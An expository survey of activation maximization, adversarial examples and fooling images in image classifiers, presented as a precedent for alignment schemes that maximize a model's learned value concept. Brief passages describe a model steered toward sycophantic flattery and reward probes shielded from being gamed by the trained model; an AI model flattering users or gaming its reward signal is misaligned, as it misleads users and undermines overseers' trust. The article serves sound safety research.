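# Activation maximization and feature visualization as a precedent for optimizing learned concepts

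## What it means to maximize a learned concept

Activation maximization is a technique for studying artificial neural networks. It searches for the input that makes a chosen part of a trained network as active as possible, while leaving the network itself unchanged. If the network takes images, the result is a picture, and using such pictures to explain what a part of a network responds to is called feature visualization. *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) named the technique, though neuroscientists had long done something similar with living brains. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) traces the idea to a 1950s experiment by David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel. They showed a cat a range of images while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired for a bar of light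 at certain positions and angles.

Some proposals for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, would locate a model's internal concept of human values and have an optimizer maximize it. But a concept that sorts good outcomes from bad ones very well might still be a poor thing to maximize. Image researchers have been maximizing learned concepts since 2009, so their results are a precedent for these proposals.

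### Units and logits

An image enters a neural network as a list of numbers, three per pixel if the image is in color. Each layer multiplies and adds the numbers it receives, using values learned in training called weights, and passes a new list to the next layer. In an image classifier, the last layer has one number for each class. The classifier in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) was trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, so its last layer has 1,000 numbers.

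A unit is any part of a network whose activity can be read as a single number. The smallest is a neuron, one entry in a layer's list of activations. Vision networks usually apply the same small detector at every position in the image, and its readings at all those positions make up a channel. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) targets channels in most of its pictures. A class output at the end of the network and a fixed mixture of many neurons are also units.

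The class outputs come in two forms. The raw score for a class is its logit, which Olah and colleagues describe as the evidence for that class. A function called softmax then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k}$$

Here $S_c$ is the logit of class $c$ and the sum runs over every class $k$. Most researchers maximize the logit, because the probability can also rise when the logits of other classes fall. For example, if a classifier with three classes gives an image a logit of 2 for dog, 1 for cat and 0 for truck, softmax gives dog a probability of 67%. If the cat logit then falls to −1 and the truck logit to −2 while the dog logit stays at 2, the probability of dog rises to 94%, although the image contains no more evidence of a dog than before.

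Simonyan and colleagues chose the logit for this reason, and found that maximizing the probability gave less clear images. Olah and colleagues found the same but suggest another possible cause, that softmax is harder to optimize through. However, maximizing a logit does nothing to hold down the scores of similar classes. An image that raises the score for hartebeest, an African antelope, is likely to raise the score for impala too, perhaps even higher, because the two animals look alike. Nguyen and colleagues therefore favor the logarithm of the softmax probability, which rises with the target's logit and falls as the other classes' logits rise.

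### Following the gradient

Let $a(x)$ be the activity of the chosen unit when the network receives input $x$. The partial derivative of $a(x)$ with respect to one number in the image is the rate at which $a(x)$ changes as that number rises slightly and the rest stay fixed. The gradient, $\nabla a(x)$, is the list of these partial derivatives, one per number in the image. A positive entry means that raising that value slightly will excite the unit, a negative entry means that lowering it slightly will, and a large entry of either sign means that the unit is sensitive to that value. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients for training, also computes this one. Activation maximization changes the image while holding the weights fixed, whereas training adjusts the weights for given images.

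The general objective is

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \,[\,a(x) - \lambda R(x)\,]$$

Here $x$ ranges over all possible inputs. $R(x)$ is the regularizer, a penalty or restriction that keeps the search away from inputs that score high but look unnatural, and $\lambda$ (lambda), which is zero or larger, sets how heavily the penalty counts. "Arg max" means the $x$ for which the bracket is largest, and $x^*$ is that input. Simonyan and colleagues used a class logit for $a(x)$ and the sum of the squared pixel values for $R(x)$. Erhan and colleagues used a hard constraint instead of a penalty, keeping the overall magnitude of the image (the square root of that same sum) equal to the average for their dataset.

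The search climbs toward $x^*$ in small steps, a procedure called gradient ascent:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \varepsilon\,[\nabla a(x_t) - \lambda \nabla R(x_t)]$$

Here $x_t$ is the image after $t$ steps and $\varepsilon$ is the step size, which researchers pick by trial.

In a toy case, an image has three gray pixels, with values measured from average gray, so positive is brighter and negative is darker. The unit is $a(x) = 2x_1 - x_2 + 0.5x_3$, the penalty $R(x)$ is the sum of squares, $\lambda = 0.5$, and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The search starts from plain gray, (0, 0, 0), where the unit's value is 0. The unit's gradient is (2, −1, 0.5), and the penalty's gradient is zero at this point. One step gives (0.2, −0.1, 0.05), which makes the first pixel brighter, the second darker, and the third slightly brighter, and raises the unit's value to 0.525. On the next step, the penalty subtracts (0.2, −0.1,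 0.05) from the unit's gradient, leaving (1.8, −0.9, 0.45). The image moves to (0.38, −0.19, 0.095), where the unit's value is just under 1. The steps keep shrinking, and the image settles at (2, −1, 0.5).

That final image is a copy of the unit's weights. Erhan and colleagues note that, in general, the best input of a given magnitude for a first-layer unit is proportional to its weights. The toy case also shows why some limit is necessary. With $\lambda = 0$ there would be no best image, because brightening the first pixel would always raise the unit's reading further.

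Deeper units are harder to maximize because their gradient differs from one image to the next, so the search has to recompute it after every step. A deep unit behaves roughly like the toy unit only near a given image, and Simonyan and colleagues use that approximation to map which pixels of a photograph matter most for its class. The activation may also have many local maxima, and the starting point determines which one gradient ascent climbs. In practice, $x^*$ is a very good input, but there is no proof that it is the best. To address this, Erhan and colleagues ran the search from nine random starting images and kept the result with the highest activation.

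### Concepts as directions

A concept need not have its own neuron. The activity of a layer with $d$ neurons is a list of $d$ numbers, or a point in $d$-dimensional space. A direction in that space combines the neurons in fixed proportions, and a concept direction is one along which a concept, such as honesty, becomes stronger. Multiplying the layer's activity $h(x)$ by the direction $v$ entry by entry and adding the products gives $a(x) = v \cdot h(x)$. This is a single number, so a concept direction is a unit, and the objective above applies to it unchanged.

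The idea that networks represent concepts as directions, known as the linear representation hypothesis, gained much of its prominence from language models, which are networks that predict the next piece of a text. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) starts from the 2013 discovery that when a network turns words into lists of numbers, "king" minus "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman". This suggests a gender direction that leads from the male word to the female one. The strong form of the hypothesis, that networks represent every concept this way, is false, since some language models place the days of the week around a circle. Even where directions exist, how well researchers can find them depends heavily on which concept they name. In a network trained on records of the board game Othello, researchers looking for a direction that separated black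 stones from white could read it with only 62 to 75% accuracy, but accuracy reached 99% when they looked for "my stone" against "your stone". The network encoded the second distinction as a direction, which nobody could have known in advance from the rules of the game.

Researchers usually find a concept direction by subtraction. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) takes the difference in a language model's internal activity between responses that show a trait, such as sycophancy (insincere flattery), and responses that do not. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) averages 500 such differences for each concept, from five pairs of contrasting prompts and 100 questions.

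Being able to read a concept from a network doesn't mean you can control it. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a concept from a network's internal activity, and accurate predictions show only that the information is there. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger claim only when changing the activity also changes the network's behavior, since only then is there evidence that the network uses the concept to produce its output.

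A value feature is a unit or concept direction in a language model that tracks what people value or what the model prefers. These can differ, since a model could represent human values accurately and prefer something else. Recent candidates are the internal representations of emotion concepts that Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and reported in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. These representations predict which options the model will say it prefers.

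### Three ways to turn a concept up

A researcher who has found a concept's direction can strengthen the concept by using the gradient ascent described above to search for an input that activates that direction. The weights stay fixed and the network runs normally, so some real input can cause any activity that results.

Another method, steering, leaves the input unchanged and adds the direction to the network's activity while the network runs. At a chosen layer the activity $h$ becomes $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The weights do not change. In the Anthropic experiments, a model steered along the sycophancy direction began to flatter the user. Steering requires no search, because if $v$ has length one, adding $\alpha v$ raises the reading along $v$ at that layer by exactly $\alpha$. The only uncertainty is how the rest of the network responds to the altered activity,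 which may be a pattern that no input would produce.

The remaining method is to train the weights so that the network's outputs excite the concept. Prasad and colleagues, at the interpretability company Goodfire, did this to reduce false statements by Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open language model from Google. They trained probes on the model's internal activity to recognize good corrections and retractions of false claims. They then had the model write its own corrections and retractions and used the probes' readings as the reward in reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to make high-reward outputs more frequent. The probes read the activity of a frozen copy of the original model, because the weights being trained could otherwise change in ways that raise the readings without making the text more truthful. The reward also included scores for legibility and staying on topic, which serve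 a similar purpose to $R(x)$.

The vision researchers searched only over input images, without directly editing the classifier's activations or weights, so their results bear on steering only indirectly. The results relate more closely to training when the scoring network is a frozen copy of the model, as it was at Goodfire. The outputs of the model being trained are then the frozen copy's inputs, and training pushes the model toward outputs that produce a high reading on that copy.

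### When a measure becomes a target

The networks discussed here were trained and tested on photographs, but the search for $x^*$ ranges over a much larger set of images. CaffeNet, a classifier common in this research, takes images of 227 by 227 pixels in three colors, or 154,587 numbers. If each number can take 256 values, there are $256^{154{,}587}$ possible images, nearly all of them unlike anything a camera has recorded. Test accuracy shows how the dog logit behaves on photographs, but not where in that whole space it is highest.

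The general form of this problem is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops tracking its goal once it is optimized hard. Charles Goodhart, a British economist writing about monetary policy in 1975, remarked that a statistical pattern tends to break down when people start using it "for control purposes". *Embedded Agency* (2019), a study of open problems in the theory of AI agents, describes four mechanisms behind the law. In the mildest, the measure is an imperfect basis for selection: a coach who picks basketball players by height alone will get a team somewhat worse than one would expect from its height, because height and skill correlate imperfectly. In the second, the measure correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it, as when someone carries an umbrella to make it rain. In the third, an adversary manipulates the measure. The extremal case is closest to activation maximization: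 the correlation holds over the ordinary range, but optimization pushes beyond it. Mild optimization may give no warning of this failure, because it stays within the range where the measure works.

How bad the outcome is depends on the errors in the measure. Write the unit's reading as $a(x) = g(x) + e(x)$, where $g(x)$ is how much of the concept the input has and $e(x)$ is the error. A search for the largest $a$ can find inputs with a large $g$ or inputs with a large $e$. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the result depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how often very large errors occur. Long tails make trouble more likely because a hard enough search will find the rare enormous errors. They call Goodhart's law weak when over-optimizing the measure is merely useless for the true goal, and strong when it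 does harm.

One response is to optimize less hard. A quantilizer, as *Embedded Agency* describes it, starts from a distribution of options that people already trust, discards all but the top fraction $f$ by the measure, and picks at random from the rest. If the average error over the trusted distribution is at most $c$, the expected overestimate of the pick is at most $c/f$. This bound is $100c$ for the top 1% and $1000c$ for the top 0.1%. The regularizer in activation maximization has a related effect, since a larger $\lambda$ keeps the search closer to ordinary images but lowers the activation it reaches.

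Images are a good test case because anyone who maximizes a dog logit can look at the result and judge, without relying on the network, whether it is a dog. With human values, people would use a model's concept largely because they can't write down exactly what they want, and for the same reason they would find it hard to tell whether an extreme outcome that scored well was good.

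## The first maximized images, 2009 to 2014

The researchers who first maximized units expected to get something like a picture of whatever the unit represented. Erhan and colleagues reasoned that the pattern a unit responds to most strongly would be a good first description of what the unit does, and Simonyan and colleagues set out to generate an image "representative of the class". Their own images seemed to support this expectation, but other results from 2013 and 2014 did not. By the end of 2014 it was clear that a network could give an almost perfect score for a class to an image that looked like television static.

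### Digits and small patches

Erhan and colleagues studied networks with three hidden layers trained on unlabeled images. Some were trained on 2.5 million distorted copies of the handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel grayscale images. Others were trained on 100,000 patches of natural photographs, each 12 by 12 pixels. Without labels, the networks had no class outputs to maximize, so the targets were units in the hidden layers, and nobody knew beforehand what these units responded to.

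The pictures were legible, with some third-layer units in the digit networks favoring shapes that resembled digits but weren't quite digits, and deeper units in the patch networks favoring gratings and corners. More surprisingly, most of the nine searches for each unit arrived at roughly the same pattern with roughly the same activation. Erhan and colleagues also fed each unit's best pattern to the other units, and it mostly activated the unit it came from.

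The maximized images looked more like pieces of digits than whole ones. Erhan and colleagues used two kinds of network, one of which can also generate images while a chosen unit stays switched on, and the images it generated looked like whole digits. The searches also stopped converging on a single answer on slightly larger patches of 20 by 20 pixels. The team suspected that the method had worked because digits and tiny patches are simple, and thought it perhaps unrealistic to expect such tidy summaries for larger images.

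### Class scores on photographs

Four years later, Simonyan and colleagues used much larger images and an ImageNet classifier whose top prediction was correct for about 60% of validation photographs. The search began at the average training image, and a penalty on squared pixel values limited how far it moved from there. The resulting pictures contained recognizable pieces of each class, such as dog faces, fox ears and cup handles, often repeated across the image.

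Simonyan and colleagues interpreted these images as showing the network's learned notion of a class. They didn't report how confidently the network classified them. A viewer who knows the label is "fox" will quickly find the ears, so the images are weak evidence that the network's notion of what a fox looks like matches the viewer's.

### Adversarial examples

In the same month, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported a search of much the same kind from a different starting point. They began with an image that a network classified correctly, picked a wrong label $l$, and looked for the smallest change $r$ that would produce that label:

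$$\min_r \|r\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

Here $f(x+r)$ is the label the network gives the changed image, $m$ is the number of pixel values, and the last condition keeps every value between 0 and 1. The problem is too hard to solve exactly, so they minimized a weighted sum of the size of the change and the network's loss on label $l$. That sum is the activation maximization objective with a different regularizer $R(x)$, which measures the distance from the starting image instead of from plain gray.

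They found such a change for every image they tried on every network they studied, including several small digit classifiers, the ImageNet classifier AlexNet, and a network with about a billion weights trained on YouTube images. In their examples, AlexNet labeled every altered picture an ostrich. The average change was 0.0065 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 256 levels in an ordinary digital image.

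Random noise is far less damaging than adversarial changes. Digits under noise so heavy that people could hardly read them still got the right label 51% of the time. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth of that size reduced accuracy to zero.

Szegedy and colleagues tested whether this weakness was specific to one network by splitting the MNIST training images into two halves. They made adversarial changes for a network trained on the first half, scaled them up to a size of 0.1, and fed the altered digits to other networks. A network with different layer sizes, trained on the same half, misclassified 98% of them. A network trained on the other half misclassified 43%. Random noise of the same size caused error rates below 3% in both. Much of the weakness therefore came from something the networks had in common.

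In the same paper, Szegedy and colleagues picked random directions in a layer's activity and found the held-out images that scored highest along each. Those images shared visible features about as clearly as the top images for single neurons did. A direction can thus look meaningful on natural images even if nobody chose it for its meaning, which matters for anyone who wants to maximize one. Szegedy and colleagues cautioned that this kind of inspection does not explain how the network behaves on other inputs.

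### Fooling images

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) searched for images that a classifier would assign to a given class, without requiring the images to stay close to an existing photograph. They had hoped the results would be recognizable. They tested LeNet, which misclassifies 0.94% of MNIST digits, and a version of AlexNet trained on 1.3 million photographs.

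Most of their searches used evolution instead of gradients. The algorithm kept the best image found so far for each class, randomly altered one of these images, and ran the result through the network. The new image replaced the current best in any class where it scored higher. They encoded images in two ways. In the direct encoding, an image is a list of pixel values that start as random noise and mutate independently. In the indirect encoding, a small network takes a pixel's position and returns its color, so one mutation changes many pixels together and tends to produce symmetry and repetition. Visitors to a website called Picbreeder had already used the indirect encoding to evolve pictures of recognizable objects by choosing the ones they liked, and AlexNet's top guess often fit the names visitors had given the pictures.

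The median confidence that the networks gave to the evolved images was:

| Encoding | LeNet (digits) | AlexNet (photographs) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 99.99% after 200 generations | 21.59% after 20,000 generations |
| Indirect | 99.99% after 200 generations | 88.11% after 5,000 generations |

Hardly any of the images were recognizable to a person who didn't know the label. The indirectly encoded patterns scored as well as real photographs that AlexNet classifies correctly, for which its median confidence is 86.7%. The direct encoding mostly failed on AlexNet, but for 45 of the 1,000 classes it produced static-like images that AlexNet classified with at least 99% confidence.

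Nguyen and colleagues also repeated the gradient ascent of Simonyan and colleagues, with small changes, and reached 99.99% confidence on images that were mostly unrecognizable. A penalty on squared pixel values made the images clearer and lowered the average confidence to 98.6%, an early sign that constraints could make images more legible with little loss of confidence. These results did the most to end the expectation that a maximized image would look like its class. Adversarial examples had already shown that a classifier could be wrong about an image very close to a photograph, and fooling images showed that activation maximization, which searches for the best example of a class, could produce an image that looked nothing like the class.

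The patterns still contained features of their classes. The "starfish" image had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white. When Nguyen and colleagues deleted some of the repeated elements from an image, the network's confidence often fell slightly, so the extra copies had been adding to the score. A network that had learned the overall structure of a remote control should have given a lower score to endless rows of buttons, which real photographs rarely contain. The evolutionary search had found the features that distinguish a class from the other 999, and a classifier needs only those.

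Nguyen and colleagues tried to fix the problem by putting the fooling images into a class of their own, retraining the network, and evolving new images against it. On MNIST they repeated this up to a fifteenth network. By then about a quarter of the training images were fooling images, but the median confidence for newly evolved ones was still 99.15%. On ImageNet a single round with 9,000 fooling images worked much better, reducing the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%.

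The ImageNet success was narrow. The retrained network also put 45 of 70 Picbreeder images into the fooling class, although those were recognizable pictures, so it had learned to detect the style of the indirect encoding. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that this style is easier to tell apart from photographs than from digits. They evolved the new images with the same encoding, so it is unclear how the retrained network would have done against a different kind of search. Averaging the scores of three different networks didn't solve the problem either, since evolution still found images with at least 90% confidence for 231 classes.

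### Scores far from any photograph

Training only pushes the correct logit above the others on the training photographs, but the resulting boundaries divide the entire space of possible images among the classes. The region classified as "starfish" contains the starfish photographs and an enormous number of other images. A search for the highest score moves deep into that region, away from the boundaries, and nothing makes it stop near the photographs.

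This was the leading hypothesis of Nguyen and colleagues. They argued that classifiers learn only the probability of a label given an image, while generative models also learn how probable the image itself is and could in principle discount a confident label on an improbable image. No generative model could handle ImageNet in 2014, so they couldn't test the idea there. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) reported that one generative model trained on MNIST misclassified 97.5% of adversarial digits, so being generative was not enough to protect a model.

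### The linear account

Szegedy and colleagues guessed in 2013 that adversarial examples sit in tiny pockets scattered through image space like fractions among the real numbers, so that one is always nearby but a random pick almost never hits one. Goodfellow and colleagues, including two people who had worked on the 2013 paper, argued that the regions are broad and exist because networks behave too much like simple weighted sums.

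Suppose a score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, $w \cdot x$. Adding a change $\eta$ to the image gives

$$w \cdot (x + \eta) = w \cdot x + w \cdot \eta$$

If no pixel value may change by more than $\varepsilon$, the score rises most when every value with a positive weight increases by $\varepsilon$ and every value with a negative weight decreases by $\varepsilon$. Each change raises the score, so with $n$ values and weights of average magnitude $m$, the total increase is $\varepsilon m n$.

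A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has $224 \times 224 \times 3 = 150{,}528$ values. Let the average weight have a size of 0.01 and let each value change by 0.007, which is the amount Goodfellow and colleagues used against GoogLeNet, another ImageNet classifier, where it corresponds to the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. Each value adds only 0.00007 to the score, but together they add

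$$0.007 \times 0.01 \times 150{,}528 \approx 10.5$$

If a wrong class was 5 logits behind the right one, it is now 5.5 ahead. If those are the only two classes, its probability rises from 0.7% to 99.6%. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, which is why noise does so little harm. If every weight has a size of 0.01, the typical combined effect of random changes is $0.00007 \times \sqrt{150{,}528}$, or about 0.03.

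For a deep network, Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the weights with the gradient at a given image. Their fast gradient sign method takes a single step, $\eta = \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x J)$, where $J$ is the training loss for the correct label. One step of 0.25 per pixel, a visible change on MNIST, made a digit network misclassify 89.4% of the test images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its mistakes. A step this large would be unlikely to work so well if networks were wildly nonlinear, because the gradient at one image would then be a poor guide to what happens some distance away. As the researchers moved further in the same direction, the wrong labels stayed the same over a wide stretch, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets.

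The account also explains fooling images, since a weighted sum keeps growing with distance from the data. Goodfellow and colleagues fed 10,000 images of random noise to a digit network, and for 98.35% of them it gave some digit a probability above one half, with an average confidence of 92.8%. Many of the noise values lay outside the range of a real image, which made the network's task harder. They also tried to make a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, assign noise to a particular class. A single gradient step from random noise succeeded 75.3% of the time on average, and every time for frogs and trucks. They concluded that the elaborate patterns in the evolved images came from the search procedure and were not necessary for fooling a network. If so, part of what appears in any maximized image comes from the method used to make it.

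A proof followed a few years later. Many networks are built from ReLU neurons, which output either zero or their input, and such a network is linear within each of a finite number of regions. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, observed that an input multiplied by larger and larger numbers eventually enters a region that it never leaves. There, each logit changes at a constant rate, so the fastest-rising one pulls further ahead and the confidence approaches 100%. The result holds for almost every input under a mild condition on the weights, but it doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values have a maximum.

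### Where the linear account falls short

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that the sum above ignores the growth of the score itself. If the weights keep the same size, the score and the change in it both grow with the number of pixels, so their ratio stays the same. To test this, they enlarged MNIST digits from 28 to 200 pixels on a side, and the changes needed to fool a linear classifier were no less visible than before. So 10.5 is a large shift only if the ordinary gaps between logits are smaller, and the number of pixels alone doesn't guarantee that.

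They also built a case where a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is black for one class and white for the other. The trained classifier ignores the left half, so changing its answer requires a visible change to the right half. They argue that adversarial examples arise when the boundary between classes tilts along directions in which the training images barely vary, until it lies very close to the data. This tilt hardly reduces accuracy, so training does little to prevent it.

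Other evidence is mixed. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) proves that deep networks with random weights have adversarial examples because they compute nearly linear functions, which supports Goodfellow and colleagues. But *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), which attributes adversarial examples to real but fragile patterns in the data, notes that less linear classifiers are not more robust. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, found that the boundary stays close to an image across large, continuous sets of directions, so adversarial regions are broad, as Goodfellow and colleagues had argued. But the boundaries are measurably curved, and training on adversarial examples makes them flatter, which fits poorly with the theory that too much linearity causes adversarial examples.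 Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, wrote that there was still no consensus on the mechanism.

*Feature Visualization* traces part of the fine-grained noise in maximized images to the design of vision networks. Many layers shrink the image by moving their detectors several pixels at a time or by pooling neighboring values, and backpropagation through such layers leaves a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. Gradient ascent then adds that checkerboard to the image at every step.

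Later work also reports that most images a classifier scores highly for a class look nothing like it, and treats linearity as one of several possible causes. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025), whose experiments include a vision transformer, a newer type of network, still describes unconstrained maximization over pixels as producing noisy, unnatural images. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) ran gradient ascent from random noise until a classifier assigned the chosen class a probability above 90%, then estimated in how many independent directions the resulting images varied. For a standard ImageNet network, the images varied in more than 130,000 of the 150,528 available directions, compared with about 20 for photographs of a single class. They repeated the measurement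 on CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a caption, and found that images matching "a photo of a bedroom" varied in about as many directions as images matching a string of random letters.

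## Which constraints made the images recognizable, 2014 to 2026

From 2014 onward, researchers looked for ways to keep the search away from high-scoring noise without changing the classifier. Olah and colleagues place these methods on a scale by how strongly they restrict the search, from no restriction to searching only real photographs for the ones that activate the unit most. Another line of work changes the network instead, by training it on adversarial examples.

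### Limits on pixel values

The penalty on squared pixel values shrinks them slightly toward zero at every step, which keeps a search from raising the unit's activation endlessly by increasing the contrast. In the three-pixel toy case, each step multiplies the image by 0.9 and then adds a tenth of the unit's gradient. Nguyen and colleagues applied this shrinking directly in one of their 2014 searches, multiplying the image by 0.99 at each step.

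Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, used a penalty that is weaker for ordinary pixels and stronger for extreme ones. It grows with the sixth power of a pixel's intensity, so a pixel at twice the typical intensity is penalized 64 times as heavily as a typical one. They also capped every pixel at twice the typical intensity, but the cap alone wasn't enough because it left many pixels at the maximum.

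Static can consist entirely of moderate pixel values, so a limit on intensity still leaves room for noise. Mahendran and Vedaldi therefore added a penalty on total variation, which measures how much neighboring pixels differ. For a grayscale image it is

$$R_{TV}(x) = \sum_{u,v}\left[(x_{u+1,v}-x_{u,v})^2 + (x_{u,v+1}-x_{u,v})^2\right]^{\gamma/2}$$

Here $x_{u,v}$ is the pixel in column $u$ and row $v$, and $\gamma$ sets how much more one big jump is penalized than several small ones. Suppose a row of pixels rises from 0 to 10. With $\gamma = 1$, the penalty is 10 whether the rise takes one jump or two steps of 5. With $\gamma = 2$, the penalty is 100 for one jump and 50 for two steps, which pushes the search toward gradual changes. A row of ten pixels that alternates between 0 and 10 has nine jumps, so its penalty is high with either value. Setting $\gamma$ to 1 left isolated spikes in the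 images, while 1.5 and 2 removed the spikes but made the images blurrier. Mahendran and Vedaldi settled on 2.

With these penalties and small random shifts of the image, Mahendran and Vedaldi's pictures for classes such as "tree frog" and "black swan" contained easily recognizable parts of the object, and sometimes whole objects, but the parts were scattered and jumbled. They attributed the jumble to the networks, whose class scores depend little on an object's pose or on whether something covers part of it. When they rebuilt photographs from the activity of the deepest layers, a scrambled set of parts likewise produced nearly the same activity as the original.

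### Blurring

Any image is a sum of waves, which look like soft stripes. Each wave has a direction, a frequency (how closely the stripes are packed), a magnitude (how strong their contrast is) and a phase (where the stripes fall). The Fourier transform converts an image from a list of pixels into a list of waves. Photographs have most of their contrast in low-frequency waves, while the noise in images made by activation maximization is mostly high-frequency.

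Blurring weakens high frequencies most. Suppose a blur replaces each pixel with half its own value plus a quarter of the value on either side. Stripes one pixel wide vanish, while stripes that repeat every 20 pixels keep 98% of their contrast. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, blurred the image during the search. As Mahendran and Vedaldi describe the method, it also set to zero any pixel that had a small value or little effect on the unit. In the notation of the 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues, an operation $r$ takes the place of the penalty:

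$$x_{t+1} = r(x_t) + \varepsilon\,\nabla a(x_t)$$

Since $r$ needs no gradient of its own, it can be any operation that makes an image look more ordinary.

Nguyen and colleagues had already tried a light blur after every step in 2014, and their pictures became more recognizable. But sharp edges also contain high frequencies, so blurring softens the outlines of objects along with the noise. *Feature Visualization* lists two later remedies. One is a bilateral filter, which smooths flat areas but preserves edges. The other is to blur the gradient instead of the image, so that fine detail can still build up where the gradient keeps adding it.

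### DeepDream

In June 2015, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka of Google published *Inceptionism*, whose pictures made activation maximization famous. They began with an image of random noise and changed it step by step toward a class such as "banana". This worked poorly until they required neighboring pixels to be correlated, as they are in photographs. One classifier's images for "dumbbell" showed dumbbells with muscular arms attached, perhaps because someone was holding the dumbbell in every training image. The requirement about neighboring pixels has nothing to do with arms, so the arms are good evidence about what the classifier had learned.

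They also maximized a whole layer at once, starting from a photograph, which is the technique now known as DeepDream. The quantity to maximize is the sum of the squared activations in the layer:

$$a(x) = \sum_i h_i(x)^2$$

The gradient of $h_i^2$ is $2h_i$ times the gradient of $h_i$, so a neuron with an activation of 3 contributes three times as much to the change in the image as an equally sensitive neuron with an activation of 1. Mordvintsev and colleagues summarized the instruction to the network as "Whatever you see there, I want more of it!" A cloud that looked slightly like a bird became more birdlike, which raised the bird-related activations further, until a detailed bird appeared.

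The starting photograph acts as a constraint because the search begins near an ordinary image and elaborates on it. The photograph also influences what appears. Horizons filled with towers and pagodas, and leaves with birds and insects. The training data affect the result too, as the network that turned clouds into animals had been trained mostly on pictures of animals.

### Random shifts, rotations and scalings

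*Inceptionism* also introduced random shifts, often called jitter. At each step the search moves the image a few pixels in a random direction before computing the gradient. Later versions also rotate and resize it. The search then maximizes the average reading over all these transformations $\tau$:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x\; \mathbb{E}_\tau\,[\,a(\tau(x))\,]$$

Randomly shifting the image during the search rules out patterns that work only in one exact position. Suppose a pattern of stripes one pixel wide activates a unit at 5, and moving it by one pixel swaps the bright and dark stripes and changes the activation to −5. Over random shifts the activation averages 0, so the search does not favor the pattern. Stripes 20 pixels wide hardly change when they move by one pixel, so their activation stays about the same.

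Mahendran and Vedaldi combined their penalties with jitter, which randomly shifts the image during optimization, and got larger and crisper structures in the picture for AlexNet's "tree frog" class. They attribute the improvement to the way shifting spreads out the checkerboard pattern that early layers leave in the gradient. Olah and colleagues report that even small transformations are very effective, especially when combined with a penalty on high frequencies. In their recipe, each of 2,560 steps shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, resizes it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and shifts it again by up to 8 pixels.

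### Searching over waves

Olah and colleagues slowed the search's movement toward high frequencies instead of penalizing them. They optimized the image's frequency components rather than its pixels, rescaling them so that each frequency carried equal energy, which is not the case in photographs. They also decorrelated the color channels, which are strongly correlated in real images.

The rescaling sets each wave's strength in the image to $w$ times the number that the search adjusts, with a large $w$ for coarse waves and a small one for fine waves. One step of gradient ascent with step size $\varepsilon$ changes the adjusted number by $\varepsilon w$ times the gradient with respect to the wave's strength, so the strength changes by $\varepsilon w^2$ times that gradient. A coarse wave with $w = 10$ therefore changes 100 times as fast as a fine wave with $w = 1$ and the same gradient.

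This change of coordinates leaves every image reachable with the same score and changes only which images the search reaches first. Olah and colleagues were unsure whether it merely speeds up the search or also leads to different peaks. Pictures from the ordinary search kept improving as they increased the number of steps exponentially, which suggests that it was just slow. But the new coordinates reduced high-frequency patterns even with every other constraint switched off. Whichever explanation is right, the new coordinates made the pictures look much better, and adding random transformations improved them further.

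The method was less successful on newer networks. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, used it to maximize the class logits of a vision transformer and found that the resulting images had far more high-frequency content than photographs. They saw no such excess in older networks such as VGG. They suspect that in very deep networks, favoring low frequencies only delays the high ones.

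Their own method, MACO, takes away the search's control over magnitudes. It fixes the magnitude $r$ of every wave at its average over the ImageNet photographs, and the search adjusts only the phases $\varphi$:

$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(r\,e^{i\varphi})$$

Here $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns a list of waves back into an image. Fel and colleagues left phase free because psychological experiments indicate that people recognize objects mainly by phase. The fixed magnitudes replace the penalty, so there is no $\lambda$ to tune, and two kinds of random change, cropping and added noise, are enough instead of ten.

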